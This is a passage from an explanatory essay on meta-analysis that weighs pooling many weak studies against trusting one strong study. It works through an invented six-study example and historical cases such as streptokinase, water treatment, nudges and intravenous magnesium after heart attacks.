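# Pooling many weak studies or trusting one strong study when evidence is scarce and varied

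## How studies are pooled, and what the choice is

Meta-analysis is a statistical method that combines the estimates of several studies into one, usually as a weighted average. Researchers in medicine, psychology, education and economics use it, and the number of studies they combine varies widely. Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?*, found a median of 21 studies per meta-analysis, with 11 in pharmacology and more than 50 in business and economics.

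The studies on a question are rarely equally good. Often several are small or poorly designed, and one large, careful study gives a different answer. An analyst can average them all, report only the strong study, or combine them all but give the weak ones less weight. People who agree on the arithmetic still disagree about which to choose, because each option rests on a different assumption about why the results differ.

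### Six studies of one treatment

In an invented example, six studies measure the effect of the same treatment. Five are weak, each with a standard error of 0.20, and their estimates are 0.50, 0.10, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.65. The sixth is strong, with a standard error of 0.08, and its estimate is 0.10.

The estimates are effect sizes, which measure how much difference the treatment made on a scale all the studies share. Here the scale is the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between the treated and untreated groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. An effect of 0.50 means the average treated person scored half a standard deviation higher than the average untreated person. Medical studies often report ratios instead, such as the risk of death with a drug divided by the risk without it. Analysts pool the logarithms of those ratios, and the rest of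 the procedure is the same.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. On this scale, with two equal groups, a standard error of 0.20 corresponds to about 100 participants and one of 0.08 to about 625. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. The strong study's interval is −0.06 to 0.26, which is compatible with a modest benefit or with none.

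### Averaging when every study estimates the same thing

An analyst who wants the most precise average weights each study by its inverse variance, one divided by the squared standard error. With yᵢ for the estimate of study i and SEᵢ for its standard error, the formulas are:

wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

M = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ

SE(M) = 1 / √(Σwᵢ)

Each weak study gets a weight of 1/0.04, or 25. The strong study gets 1/0.0064, or 156.25, a little over six times as much.

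Pooling the five weak studies alone gives a mean of 0.40 with a standard error of 1/√125, or 0.089. This is almost as precise as the strong study's 0.08, because the five have about 500 participants in total and the strong study has 625. Small size alone is therefore a poor reason to discard the weak studies. If chance were their only source of error, discarding them would waste nearly half the available information.

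The weighted mean of all six studies is (125 × 0.40 + 156.25 × 0.10) / 281.25 = 0.23. The strong study has 56 percent of the weight.

This is the common-effect model, also known as the fixed-effect model. Its usual confidence interval assumes that every study estimates one and the same true effect, so that the results differ only by luck. Brini and Leung (2026), in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, compare it to several people measuring the height of a single wall. The wall has one height, and any differences between the readings are measurement error. Studies of people seldom resemble that, because participants, doses, settings and outcome measures all vary. Whether the variation matters in a given collection is partly an empirical question, and the usual place to start is Cochran's Q, named after the statistician William Cochran:

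Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − M)²

Q adds up the squared distances of the study results from the common-effect mean, giving precise studies more weight. If k studies differ only by chance, Q should average about k − 1. In the example, k − 1 is 5 and Q is 10.6, about twice what chance alone would produce on average. A formal test gives a p-value of about 0.06.

That p-value does not justify assuming a single effect, because the test has little power when studies are small or few, as they usually are. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook of the health-review organisation Cochrane, warn that a non-significant result is no evidence that the effects are equal. They also advise analysts never to choose between models based on this test.

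### Averaging when the true effects differ

In the random-effects model, each study has its own true effect instead of sharing one with the others. These true effects follow a distribution, usually a bell curve, with mean μ and variance τ² (tau squared). The variation in true effects is called heterogeneity, and its standard deviation is tau. The analyst estimates both the mean and the width of the distribution.

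DerSimonian and Laird proposed the best-known estimate of that width in 1986. Their method asks how large tau squared would have to be for the expected value of Q to equal the Q actually observed:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ)

If the result is negative, the analyst sets it to zero. In the example the numerator is 10.625 − 5 = 5.625 and the denominator is 281.25 − 97.92 = 183.33. Tau squared is therefore 0.031 and tau about 0.175. Statisticians now prefer other estimators, but anyone can check this one by hand.

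Tau squared then enters the weights:

wᵢ* = 1 / (SEᵢ² + τ²)

The average uses these new weights in the same formula as before. A weak study's weight drops from 25 to 14.1. The strong study's weight drops further, from 156.25 to 27.0, and its share of the total falls from 56 percent to 28 percent. The mean rises to 0.32.

| Method | Strong study's share of weight | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
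|---|---|---|---|
| Strong study alone | 100% | 0.10 | −0.06 to 0.26 |
| Common-effect model, all six | 56% | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Random-effects model, all six | 28% | 0.32 | 0.12 to 0.52 |
| Weak studies alone (common-effect) | 0% | 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.58 |

So the same six numbers can give an estimate of 0.10, where the true effect could easily be zero, or an estimate three times as large with an interval that excludes zero.

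Disagreement among the studies halves the influence of the best one, which many people find perverse. Under the random-effects model, a study can miss the average effect because chance pushes its estimate away from its own true effect, or because that true effect differs from the average. A large sample reduces only the chance error. The strong study measures the effect in its own setting very well, but that setting is still a single draw from the distribution, however many participants the study has. When tau is large compared with the standard errors, the number of settings studied matters most, and the five weak studies cover five.

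There is a limit to how much weight the strong study can get. If it had enrolled so many people that its standard error was zero, and tau squared stayed at 0.031, its weight would be 1/0.031, or about 33, against 71 for the weak studies together. That is 32 percent of the total weight.

Real pools show the same thing. In *Evidence synthesis as the key to more coherent and efficient research*, Sutton, Cooper and Jones (2009) cite a random-effects analysis of magnesium treatment after heart attacks in which one very large trial, ISIS-4, had 93 percent of the patients but received 17 percent of the weight. They also analysed a pool of studies on persuading households to store matches and lighters out of children's reach. Those studies disagreed so much that no single new trial, however large, had any power to make the pooled result statistically significant.

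Giving small studies extra weight is sensible only if they are fair draws from the distribution of effects. Their results may instead be systematically too high, perhaps because the studies were poorly designed or because journals passed over disappointing ones. In the Cochrane chapter, Deeks and colleagues warn that when small studies differ systematically from large ones, the random-effects model makes the resulting bias worse. The common-effect model is less affected, though its assumption of a single effect is then wrong too, and they decline to recommend either model for all cases. Brini and Leung consider random effects the right choice for most collections drawn from the published literature, because true effects almost always vary. Both positions are reasonable. Brini and Leung focus on variation among the effects, while Deeks and colleagues also consider errors that tend to be larger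 in smaller studies.

### Reporting the disagreement

A random-effects mean gives little information about how much effects vary between studies. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) showed this in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* by comparing two data sets. One held eight real trials of albumin, a blood protein, in critically ill patients, and had no heterogeneity. The other held 80 invented studies with effects scattered widely on both sides of zero, built to have exactly the same random-effects mean and standard error as the albumin trials. A reader given only the mean and its confidence interval could not tell the two data sets apart, though a doctor would want to act on them quite differently.

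The number that most meta-analyses report for this purpose is I squared:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

I² is the share of the variation among the estimates that comes from heterogeneity rather than chance, with negative values again set to zero. In the example it is 5.625/10.625, or 53 percent. In the Cochrane chapter's rough guide, moderate heterogeneity runs from 30 to 60 percent and substantial heterogeneity from 50 to 90 percent, so 53 percent falls in both ranges.

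The overlap is deliberate, since I squared measures heterogeneity relative to sampling error, not how far apart the true effects are. Higgins and López-López (2025) stress in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* that it therefore rises whenever studies become more precise. If all six studies in the example had four times as many participants and tau stayed at 0.175, I squared would rise from 53 to about 82 percent, even though the true effects would be no more varied. I squared also depends on the choice of formula. For 13 trials of the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, Higgins and López-López obtained values from 47 to 94 percent depending on how they estimated the heterogeneity and sampling variances.

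Tau is more useful, because it is on the same scale as the effects themselves. The prediction interval, which Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter proposed for standard meta-analysis in their 2009 paper, turns it into a range where the true effect in a new, similar setting should lie:

M* ± t × √(τ² + SE(M*)²)

Here M* is the random-effects mean and t is a multiplier from the t-distribution, which is larger when there are fewer studies. The 2009 paper uses k − 2 degrees of freedom for t, and the current Cochrane chapter uses k − 1. In the example, M* is 0.32 with a standard error of 0.10. The Cochrane version runs from −0.20 to 0.84, and the older version from −0.24 to 0.88. Six studies give only a rough estimate of tau, so the second decimal place of either range is not very reliable. Judging by the confidence interval, the average effect is probably above zero, but both of these ranges extend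 below zero, so the effect in the next place someone tries the treatment may well not be positive.

The same thing happens with real drugs. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, reanalyzed seven placebo-controlled trials of the antidepressant vortioxetine. On a 60-point depression scale, patients on the drug improved by 3.6 points more than patients on placebo, with a confidence interval of 2.2 to 5.0. Their widest prediction interval ran from a benefit of 8.1 points to a harm of 0.9. They caution that a 95 percent prediction interval covers 95 percent of the true effects on average over many meta-analyses, and that any particular interval may cover far more or far less.

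### Two ways for a study to be weak

So far "weak" has meant imprecise, because the formulas use only each study's estimate and standard error. In ordinary use the word also means biased, and most of the dispute over pooling depends on which meaning is intended.

Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017), in *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*, distinguish imprecision from bias by imagining the same study repeated many times. The results of an imprecise but unbiased study would scatter widely but be right on average, while those of a biased study would be wrong on average, however tightly they clustered. A well-run trial with 40 patients is imprecise but may have no bias. A comparison of hundreds of thousands of medical records can be extremely precise and still mislead if the patients who received the treatment were healthier to begin with.

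Pooling more studies reduces imprecision because their chance errors cancel. It reduces bias only if the studies' biases happen to point in different directions and balance out, which Deeks and colleagues think unlikely. Suppose the treatment's true effect is 0.10 everywhere and each weak study overstates it by 0.30. Fifty such studies would average about 0.40 with a standard error of 0.028. The confidence interval would run from roughly 0.34 to 0.46, far from the true effect, yet it would look much more authoritative than the interval from five such studies because it would be narrower.

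The random-effects model offers no escape from this. In their 2009 paper Higgins and colleagues write the effect that a study evaluates as the sum of two parts, the true effect in its setting and the study's bias:

θᵢ = φᵢ + βᵢ

The usual random-effects mean estimates the average of θ, which is the average true effect plus the average bias. Tau likewise combines real differences between settings with differences in bias between studies. An analyst with good information about the biases can extend the model to remove them. Without that information, true effects and biases are hard to tell apart.

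For the six studies, Q can be split into a part that comes from disagreement among the five weak studies and a part that comes from the gap between their mean and the strong study's estimate. The weak studies contribute 4.4, where chance alone would give about 4, so they agree with one another about as well as expected. The gap contributes 6.25, where chance would give about 1. Nearly all the excess disagreement is therefore between the weak studies as a group and the strong one.

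A bias shared by the weak studies would produce that pattern. Subtracting 0.30 from each of their estimates lowers Q for all six studies to 4.4, below the 5 expected by chance. The estimate of tau drops to zero, and every method of pooling gives 0.10. But the same pattern would appear if the weak studies had no bias and the strong one happened to take place somewhere the treatment does little. In that case, 0.10 would be accurate for an unusual place, and 0.32 would be the better guess at the average. The six estimates and their standard errors can't distinguish between these explanations. An analyst has to find out how the studies recruited and measured people, who decided which results to publish, and whether the strong study's setting resembles the one where the treatment would now be used.

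## The case for pooling every study

An analyst who cannot tell whether the five weak studies share a bias, or whether the strong one took place somewhere unusual, still has to report an estimate. Supporters of pooling would average all six, because independent chance errors partly cancel. Jakobsen, Wetterslev and colleagues (2014), in *Thresholds for statistical and clinical significance in systematic reviews with meta-analytic methods*, go further, arguing that meta-analyses of trials with a low risk of bias are more reliable than single large trials. The restriction to trials with a low risk of bias narrows the claim considerably, but it is still surprising, because one large trial can have more participants than all the small ones together. The claim rests mainly on a source of error that nobody can see in the results of one trial.

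### One trial, one setting

In *The evidence provided by a single trial is less reliable*, Borm, Lemmers and colleagues (2009) apply the random-effects model to a single trial. The trial's true effect may differ from the average because of the choice of patients, the dosage, the local health system or the way the staff run the trial. An analyst can estimate how large such differences tend to be from several trials but not from one, and the usual confidence interval for a single trial leaves them out.

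The correction is easy for anyone who knows I squared, which for a single trial is τ² / (τ² + SE²). A confidence interval for the average effect should be wider than the usual one by a factor of

1 / √(1 − I²)

The factor is 1.15 when I² is 0.25, 1.41 when it is 0.50, and 2 when it is 0.75. Significance tests become unreliable for the same reason. The table gives the chance that a single trial produces a significant result when the average effect is zero, based on figures from Borm and colleagues.

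| I² for the trial | Nominal error rate 5% | Nominal error rate 1% | Nominal error rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9% | 2.6% | 0.44% |
| 0.50 | 17% | 6.9% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 20% | 10% |

Enrolling more people makes the mismatch worse, because I squared rises with precision. I squared is 0.83 for the strong study in the six-study example. If that study is used to estimate the average effect, its interval should run from −0.28 to 0.48 instead of from −0.06 to 0.26. The random-effects interval for all six studies is about half as wide as this corrected interval.

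Heterogeneity of this size is common in medicine. In *Meta-analysis with a single study*, van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman (2024) analysed 18,368 trials from 1,635 Cochrane meta-analyses and estimated a median tau of 0.16, a little over half the size of the typical average effect. They then simulated a copy of the collection in which they knew the true effects. In the simulation, a single trial's 95 percent interval contained the treatment's average effect 82 percent of the time. This fell to 63 percent among trials with statistically significant results, because selecting for significance also selects for chance overestimates.

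Their remedy is a kind of pooling. They combined each trial with what the rest of the Cochrane collection implies about how large effects usually are and how much they vary. This cut the mean squared error for the average effect by more than half, which is what doubling the sample size would have achieved. So a reader with only one trial of a treatment can still gain from thousands of trials of other treatments.

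### A single large trial against a series of small ones

IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2012), in *Obtaining evidence by a single well-powered trial or several modestly powered trials*, compared running a single trial with 80 or 90 percent power (the chance of detecting the effect it was designed to detect) with running a series of smaller trials and combining them in a random-effects meta-analysis. They assumed that the treatment had no effect on average but that its true effect varied between trials, and they calculated how often each strategy would wrongly find that the treatment works.

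The single trial's error rate was more than ten times the nominal rate, even when heterogeneity was low. The error rate for the series of smaller trials was correct. Selective publication raised the error rates of both strategies because readers see too many of the lucky results, but the series still tended to have lower rates. IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm conclude that a single trial can be conclusive only if one can rule out both heterogeneity and selective publication.

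How alarming a tenfold increase is depends on the starting rate. By the formula behind the table, a nominal false positive rate of 5 percent rises tenfold only when the trial's I squared reaches about 0.88, while a rate of 0.1 percent does so at about 0.39. Heterogeneity therefore inflates the false positive rate proportionally more at strict thresholds, which people adopt to be safe.

Even very small trials can be pooled. Borm and colleagues found that random-effects analyses of two to 20 trials, each with only 10 to 50 percent power, kept the error rate between 4.5 and 5.5 percent for I squared values from 0 to 0.75. They worry that journals will not publish small trials with disappointing results, but expect this to do little damage when each trial has at least 30 percent power.

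These results depend on what counts as an error. If a treatment's effects vary around an average of zero, it helps in some places and does harm in others. A large trial that finds a benefit may then be right about its own patients. Its result is an error only for someone who wants to know the average effect or to use the treatment somewhere else.

The comparison also favours small trials if it assumes they are as heterogeneous as large ones. IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues found that small trials were more heterogeneous in Cochrane meta-analyses from 2009 to 2013 (*Small studies are more heterogeneous than large ones*). The extra heterogeneity makes the small trials' average less precise, and it could also be a sign that some of them are biased.

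Borm and colleagues partly address the problem of bias. A flaw in the design or conduct of a single trial may go unnoticed, but later trials may not all share it. Borm and colleagues therefore want the trials in a series to be independent and to use different protocols, and they consider exact copies of one trial weak evidence. A very large trial with many centres gets some of the same benefit if its analysts treat each centre as a small study, though a shared protocol and steering committee may hide variation that would appear in ordinary practice.

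### Streptokinase

The favourite historical example of successful pooling is streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. Researchers ran 33 trials of intravenous streptokinase for heart attacks between 1959 and 1988. In *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992) calculated what the pooled result would have been after each trial.

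By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the pooled results already showed a statistically significant reduction in deaths. The odds ratio was 0.74, with a confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.92, so the odds of dying were about a quarter lower with the drug. Another 25 trials followed with 34,542 patients, most of them in the Italian GISSI trial of 1986 and the international ISIS-2 trial of 1988. The extra evidence narrowed the interval but barely moved the estimate. The drug reduced the risk of death by 19 percent in GISSI, and streptokinase alone reduced the odds of death from vascular causes by 25 percent in ISIS-2.

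Egger and Davey Smith (1995) point out in *Misleading meta-analysis* that the pooled effect was highly significant by 1977, yet doctors did not widely recommend the treatment until about ten years later, after the two large trials had confirmed the effect. If the early pooled result was good enough to act on, many patients went without a useful drug while doctors waited for those trials.

Whether it was good enough is less clear. Testing a pool again after every trial makes a significant result more likely to appear by chance, so the first one needs a stricter threshold. Boesen and Gluud (2024), in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, applied such a threshold along with a random-effects model. In their analysis, the evidence became conclusive only with the ISAM trial in 1985, twelve years after the date Lau and colleagues gave. GISSI and ISIS-2 had both started before ISAM's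 results came out.

Boesen and Gluud also doubt that the early trials should have been pooled at all. Eight of the 20 trials in their data compared streptokinase with heparin, another drug, while others used a placebo, glucose, albumin or no treatment. The largest trials counted deaths over periods from three weeks to six months, and there were serious problems with randomisation and blinding. When Boesen and Gluud kept only the trials with a placebo or an untreated control group, the pooled result had only just reached the usual significance threshold by the end of GISSI. They conclude that both large trials were justified. Gluud does not oppose pooling in general, and is also an author of the 2014 paper by Jakobsen and colleagues that ranks meta-analyses above single large trials.

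The early estimate, pooled from small, mismatched and sometimes badly run trials, was still within a few percentage points of the result from nearly 29,000 later patients. The trials' flaws may have biased their results in different directions and cancelled out, as supporters of pooling would hope, or the match may have been luck. We can't tell which from one famous success. But a doctor in 1975 who believed the pooled estimate would have done better than one who insisted on a definitive trial.

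### Water treatment and child deaths

Researchers eventually ran large trials of streptokinase. For some questions they may never do so, and without pooling there would be almost no direct evidence. One such question is whether cleaner water reduces child deaths in poor countries. Many randomized trials there have tested chlorine, filters and similar measures, but few were designed to detect an effect on deaths.

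Detecting an effect of water treatment on child deaths takes a very large trial. In the trials that Kremer, Luby and colleagues (2023) collected in *Water Treatment And Child Mortality*, about 1.7 percent of children in the control groups died each year. If water treatment lowers the odds of death by 24 percent, a trial with 80 percent power to detect this would have to follow roughly 14,000 children in each group for a year, and more if it assigned whole villages instead of individual children. Researchers therefore measure diarrhoea, which is far more common, and usually rely on what parents remember. *In the era of systematic reviews* argues that, in medical research generally, demanding a definitive answer from every trial pushes investigators toward frequent but less important outcomes and may prevent useful smaller trials from happening.

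Kremer and colleagues identified 52 trials and asked the researchers for any records of deaths. The first version of their analysis, from January 2023, pooled 15 trials with 25,300 children. In the treatment groups, 170 of 11,701 children died, compared with 339 of 13,599 in the control groups. These totals would suggest that treatment cut the risk by about 42 percent, but the trials differed in length and in the relative size of their groups. A meta-analysis compares treated and untreated children within each trial before combining the results, and that gave an odds ratio of 0.72, with an interval of 0.55 to 0.92.

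Only three of the 15 trials had an interval that excluded no effect. The five that had already published their mortality results were inconclusive as a group, with an odds ratio of 0.67 and an interval of 0.41 to 1.11. Adding the unpublished records made the pooled result conclusive. A revised version with 18 trials changed the estimate to 0.76 and narrowed the interval to 0.63 to 0.93.

This is close to an ideal case for pooling because the trials' main weakness was imprecision. All of them were randomized. Participants knew which treatment they had in all but one of the first 15, but a parent's expectations can hardly affect whether a child is alive. The main worry is missing data, since most of the 52 trials contributed no mortality data. Kremer and colleagues tested this by adding 15 imaginary short trials in which the treatment had no effect, and the pooled result remained significant.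 They also found no link between a trial's effect on diarrhoea and the availability of its mortality data. In *Evaluation of water treatment and child mortality*, Sharma Waddington and Masset (2024) praise the review for estimating deaths directly, whereas earlier work made the "bold assumption" that deaths closely follow reported illness.

The pooled estimate is much less precise for any one place. In the first version, the range for the odds ratio in a new programme was 0.29 to 1.50, which includes both a large benefit and a considerable harm. Kremer and colleagues nonetheless think a government or donor should act on the expected effect, which the revised version estimates as a 23 percent reduction. With that effect, saving a year of healthy life costs between 28 and 72 dollars, depending on how the programme delivers the chlorine.

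### The trouble with picking a winner

Someone who wanted a single study on water and child deaths could have chosen a trial of free chlorine in rural Kenya. Haushofer, Kremer and colleagues (2021), in *Water Treatment and Child Mortality*, reported that four years of chlorine had reduced deaths before age five by 63 percent, more than twice the reduction in the later pooled estimate. The trial need not have been flawed to produce such a high estimate. Its interval was wide, from 0.3 to 2.5 fewer deaths per 100 children, and when an underpowered trial reaches significance, chance has usually inflated its estimate.

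Choosing a study after seeing the results lets chance bias the answer. Suppose five equally good studies estimate the same effect, each with a standard error of 0.20. An analyst who picks the most favourable one as the best will overstate the effect by 0.23 on average, even if every study is unbiased. Few people would do this deliberately, but studies differ in dozens of ways, and it is easy to judge a study's flaws more serious when its result is unwelcome.

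A strict quality standard does not fully remove the problem, because someone has to decide how strict to be, and an analyst who already knows the results could pick the standard that gives the answer they want. Boesen and Gluud describe an analysis of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding in surgery. All 128 trials together gave conclusive evidence of benefit. The 38 trials with a low risk of bias still crossed the threshold for benefit, but with fewer patients than a conclusive answer normally requires. The two trials that had registered their plans and main outcomes in advance were far from conclusive.

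This is a good argument against picking a study by its result, but a weaker one against picking a study by its size or design, especially under a rule written down beforehand. In the six-study example, the strong study has a standard error of 0.08 whatever its estimate is. Pooling also requires choosing which trials to include and which model to use, so it reduces the analyst's freedom but doesn't eliminate it.

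### Many weak arguments

Jonah Sinick, a mathematician by training, made a similar case in 2013 for reasoning in general. He used to look for one relatively strong argument on each important question, and found that his views changed sharply whenever new evidence arrived. He concluded that strong arguments outside mathematics and the hard sciences are often much weaker than they look. People whose judgment he had come to trust seemed to rely on many independent weak arguments instead.

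Sinick's main example is the claim that studying a quantitative subject at university raises a person's earnings. He gives six weak arguments for it. For instance, graduates in these subjects earn more, and well-paid jobs in finance and software require quantitative skills. Each argument has a decent rebuttal. Abler students may choose these subjects to begin with, for example. But if each rebuttal has an independent 50 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that all six succeed is about 1.6 percent. Sinick admits that some of his rebuttals overlap, and settles for about 90 percent confidence in the claim.

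The calculation is fragile because it assumes that the arguments fail independently. If there is a 20 percent chance that one common mistake undermines all six, and each still has a 50 percent chance of failing overall, the chance that they all fail is about 20 percent instead of 1.6 percent. Even if one weak argument survives, it makes the claim only somewhat more likely to be true.

Sinick's critics raised the more practical objection that weak arguments are easy to find, so anyone can collect many for a favoured conclusion and ignore those on the other side. People whose friends all share one opinion will hear many arguments for it without trying. Sinick agreed that this was a real weakness but thought it smaller than it first appeared. He advised listing the weak arguments on both sides and comparing them, and asking opponents for theirs when the stakes are high. He argued that an honest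 search should turn up more and better arguments for a true claim than against it.

One critic doubted this, suspecting that what people find depends more on what they already believe than on what is true. That seems right for someone searching alone. Asking opponents helps, but it doesn't correct mistakes that both sides share. In Sinick's own example of a shared mistake, an investor likes a start-up because its sector is growing, colleagues approve and impressive people are joining, but a bubble could explain all three. He called selection and dependence serious weaknesses, and recommended using both ways of reasoning together.

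Studies have the same two weaknesses as arguments, because they are published selectively and share flaws. But a properly run trial is better protected than most arguments, because its authors commit to it before they know the answer. People generally think of an argument because of the conclusion it supports. Reviewers can also search a register for trials that never reported results, but there is no register of arguments that nobody thought of.

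Arguments are also harder to weight. A trial comes with a standard error, but there is no agreed way to determine whether one argument deserves six times the weight of another. Some arguments are steps in a chain, so refuting one defeats the rest, and an average of separate estimates cannot represent that dependence. Restating an argument also provides no new evidence, unlike repeating a trial with the same protocol.

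## The case for relying on the one strong study

People who prefer one strong study accept that pooling averages out chance errors, but they think bias and differences between studies are often bigger problems. If the weak studies are badly designed, pooling them carries their flaws into the average and gives it a narrower confidence interval than any single study had. If the studies measured different things, the average may not describe anything. Critics have raised both objections since the early years of meta-analysis.

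### Psychotherapy and "mega-silliness"

Smith and Glass (1977), in *Meta-Analysis of Psychotherapy Outcome Studies*, calculated 833 effect sizes from 375 controlled studies of psychotherapy and counselling. The average was 0.68 standard deviations, which puts the typical client ahead of 75 percent of untreated people. They included studies whether or not they were well designed, but recorded the quality of each design, along with 15 other features such as the therapist's experience, and checked whether these went with larger effects. They also averaged over outcomes as different as anxiety and school grades. They argued that all of these outcomes bear on well-being, and that a senator deciding on a budget might reasonably ask whether therapy has an effect on anything.

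The psychologist Hans Eysenck had maintained since 1952 that no good evidence supported psychotherapy. In *An Exercise in Mega-Silliness* (1978), he accused Smith and Glass of feeding good, bad and indifferent reports into a computer and hoping that people would stop caring about the difference. "Garbage in—garbage out", he wrote. His most specific complaint was that many studies measured outcomes by therapists' opinions of their own patients' progress. Smith and Glass had found larger effects where the measures were more subjective. Hopeful therapists would bias all of these studies in the same direction, so averaging the results would not remove the bias.

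Smith and Glass replied paragraph by paragraph, correcting a mistaken citation and saying that they had read the book Eysenck accused them of ignoring. Their 1977 paper already contained a better answer. Behavioural therapies had done 0.2 standard deviations better than other therapies, but the researchers who tested them had measured outcomes sooner and more subjectively. When Smith and Glass looked at about 50 studies that had tested both kinds of therapy side by side, the gap shrank to 0.07, which revealed the bias more clearly than any single study would have.

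Comparing the studies in a pool can show the effect of a fault only if some studies have it and others don't. If none has a placebo group, the comparison can't show what a placebo would have done. Landman and Dawes (1982), in *Psychotherapy outcome*, reanalysed a sample of the original studies to address the complaints about their quality, and upheld the positive conclusion.

Eysenck thought every existing study of psychotherapy had serious weaknesses, so he had no strong study to recommend. In his view, the only acceptable conclusion was that nobody had shown psychotherapy to work. That may be a fair verdict on the research, but it leaves patients and health services to choose without any estimate of how well it works.

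### The best evidence available

Robert Slavin, an education researcher, proposed a less severe rule in 1986, which he called best-evidence synthesis. He borrowed the idea from law, where a court may accept a typed copy of a document if the handwritten original is lost, but not if someone can produce the original. Under his rule, a reviewer should include weak studies only when there is nothing better. A comparison of similar classrooms may be worth including if nobody has run a randomized trial, but it should be left out once good trials exist.

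Slavin wanted reviewers to set their criteria for including studies in advance. Studies had to bear directly on the question, limit bias and take place in conditions like those in ordinary schools. The reviewer would then describe the included studies in enough detail for readers to judge them, and could still average their effects where that made sense.

Under this rule, whether to include the five weak studies in the six-study example depends on why they are weak. If they are well run but small, there is little reason to exclude them. If their designs inflate the results, they are excluded, and the strong study alone gives an estimate of 0.10. The difficulty is deciding what standard a study must meet to be included, as the tranexamic acid trials showed.

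Some medical reviewers now use Slavin's term for a grading scheme that gives less weight to single studies. *Effectiveness comparison of inpatient vs. outpatient pulmonary rehabilitation* counts evidence for a finding as strong only if there are at least two studies with a low risk of bias and all the studies broadly agree. A single study with a low risk of bias provides only "limited evidence", however large it is.

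### Averages of unlike things

The average of a pool of studies can be useless even when every study is valid, according to three behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada. In *Meaningless Means*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022) imagine a meta-analysis of the effects of walking, which can bring people closer to the kitchen, burn calories or take them off a cliff. An analyst could convert all three effects to the same scale and average them, but nobody would learn anything from the result.

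The three bloggers' main target was a 2022 meta-analysis of nudges, changes in how people encounter a choice, such as a reminder or a default option. It pooled 447 effects and reported an average of 0.43. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), the bloggers looked up the smallest and largest effects on food choices. The smallest, −0.24, came from an online experiment in which people imagined ordering from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes in a separate section. The largest, 3.08, came from a university cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when they were served 50% more for the same price. The average of the two, 1.42, would not help a restaurant design a menu or a canteen choose its portions. Barbara Rolls, who led the pasta study, told the bloggers that it did not involve a nudge.

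Even the 3.08 is misleading. As Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) explains, everyone who finished the pasta received the same maximum score, so the scores varied very little. Dividing the difference by their small standard deviation produced a very large effect size. For calories eaten over the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

A high tau at least shows that the effects in a pool vary, but tau can be zero even when the mean is meaningless. Simonsohn and colleagues give the example of three structures that are two storeys, two metres and two Taylor Swifts high, which have an average height of 2 with no variation.

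A meta-analysis of attempts to correct scientific misinformation reported that they were on average unsuccessful, with an effect of 0.11. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, found that it had averaged how far people corrected a false belief, counted as positive, with how much of the belief remained, counted as negative. The separate averages were 0.48 and −0.39. People had partly changed their minds, but combining the two results nearly cancelled them out.

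Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the nudge data and put the average effect near zero after correcting for publication selection. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, they agree that good practice would not pool such different nudges, but they defend the mean as the expected effect of a nudge chosen at random. A policymaker deciding whether to use more nudges in hospitals might want that number. They also point out how badly a single result can mislead. The largest effect for reminders, 1.18, came from an experiment that randomly assigned 46 teenagers to get bedtime reminders by text or none. The experiment found no significant effect in the full sample, and the 1.18 described only the 20 white participants across both groups. Maier and colleagues would use the other reminder studies to lower the estimate to 0.07.

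The point about single results is good, but the defence of the mean is weaker. Policymakers do not choose nudges at random, and the average depends on which nudges researchers happened to study, so it is useful only to someone whose options resemble the mix of nudges studied.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found that nudges in published studies changed behaviour by 8.7 percentage points on average. In *Meaningless Means #2*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022) checked the largest effects in that analysis. The top three came from one paper about a Swedish supermarket where a helper talked to shoppers about organic bananas. Telling shoppers that the organic bananas cost no more apparently raised their share of sales from 25 to 76 percent, but the researchers had compared these shoppers with the previous week's sales instead of a randomized control group. Removing that paper alone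 cut the average to 6.4 points.

DellaVigna and Linos, in *Response to "[106] Meaningless Means #2"*, call the criticisms largely fair. They rechecked the top half of their effects and found one more study that they regretted including. They also note that their main evidence was a different pool of trials, run by two teams working with American governments. Those trials mostly tested changes to official letters and messages. The pool included the unpublished ones, and its average effect was 1.4 points. So in this case the best way to correct a bad pool was to use a better one, with similar interventions and no missing results.

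Simonsohn and colleagues say that combining studies with identical treatments and measures can be informative. Medical trials often come close to this, since they may give similar patients the same drug and count the same outcome. When pooling such trials fails, the failure is harder to blame on mixing unlike studies.

### Magnesium after a heart attack

In the 1980s several small trials tested intravenous magnesium in patients who had just had a heart attack. Doctors hoped it would prevent dangerous heart rhythms and protect the heart muscle. In 1991 Koon Teo and colleagues pooled seven of these trials. Of 657 patients who received magnesium, 25 died, compared with 53 of 644 in the control groups, so magnesium seemed to cut the odds of death by 55 percent. The next year a larger British trial called LIMIT-2 found a 24 percent reduction in deaths. By 1993 some of the researchers involved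 called magnesium effective, safe, simple and inexpensive.

ISIS-4, published in 1995, randomized 58,050 patients. Slightly more people died with magnesium than without it, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

| Evidence | Patients | Deaths with magnesium | Deaths without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven small trials, pooled in 1991 | 1,301 | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| LIMIT-2, 1992 | 2,316 | 7.8% | 10.3% |
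| ISIS-4, 1995 | 58,050 | 7.6% | 7.2% |
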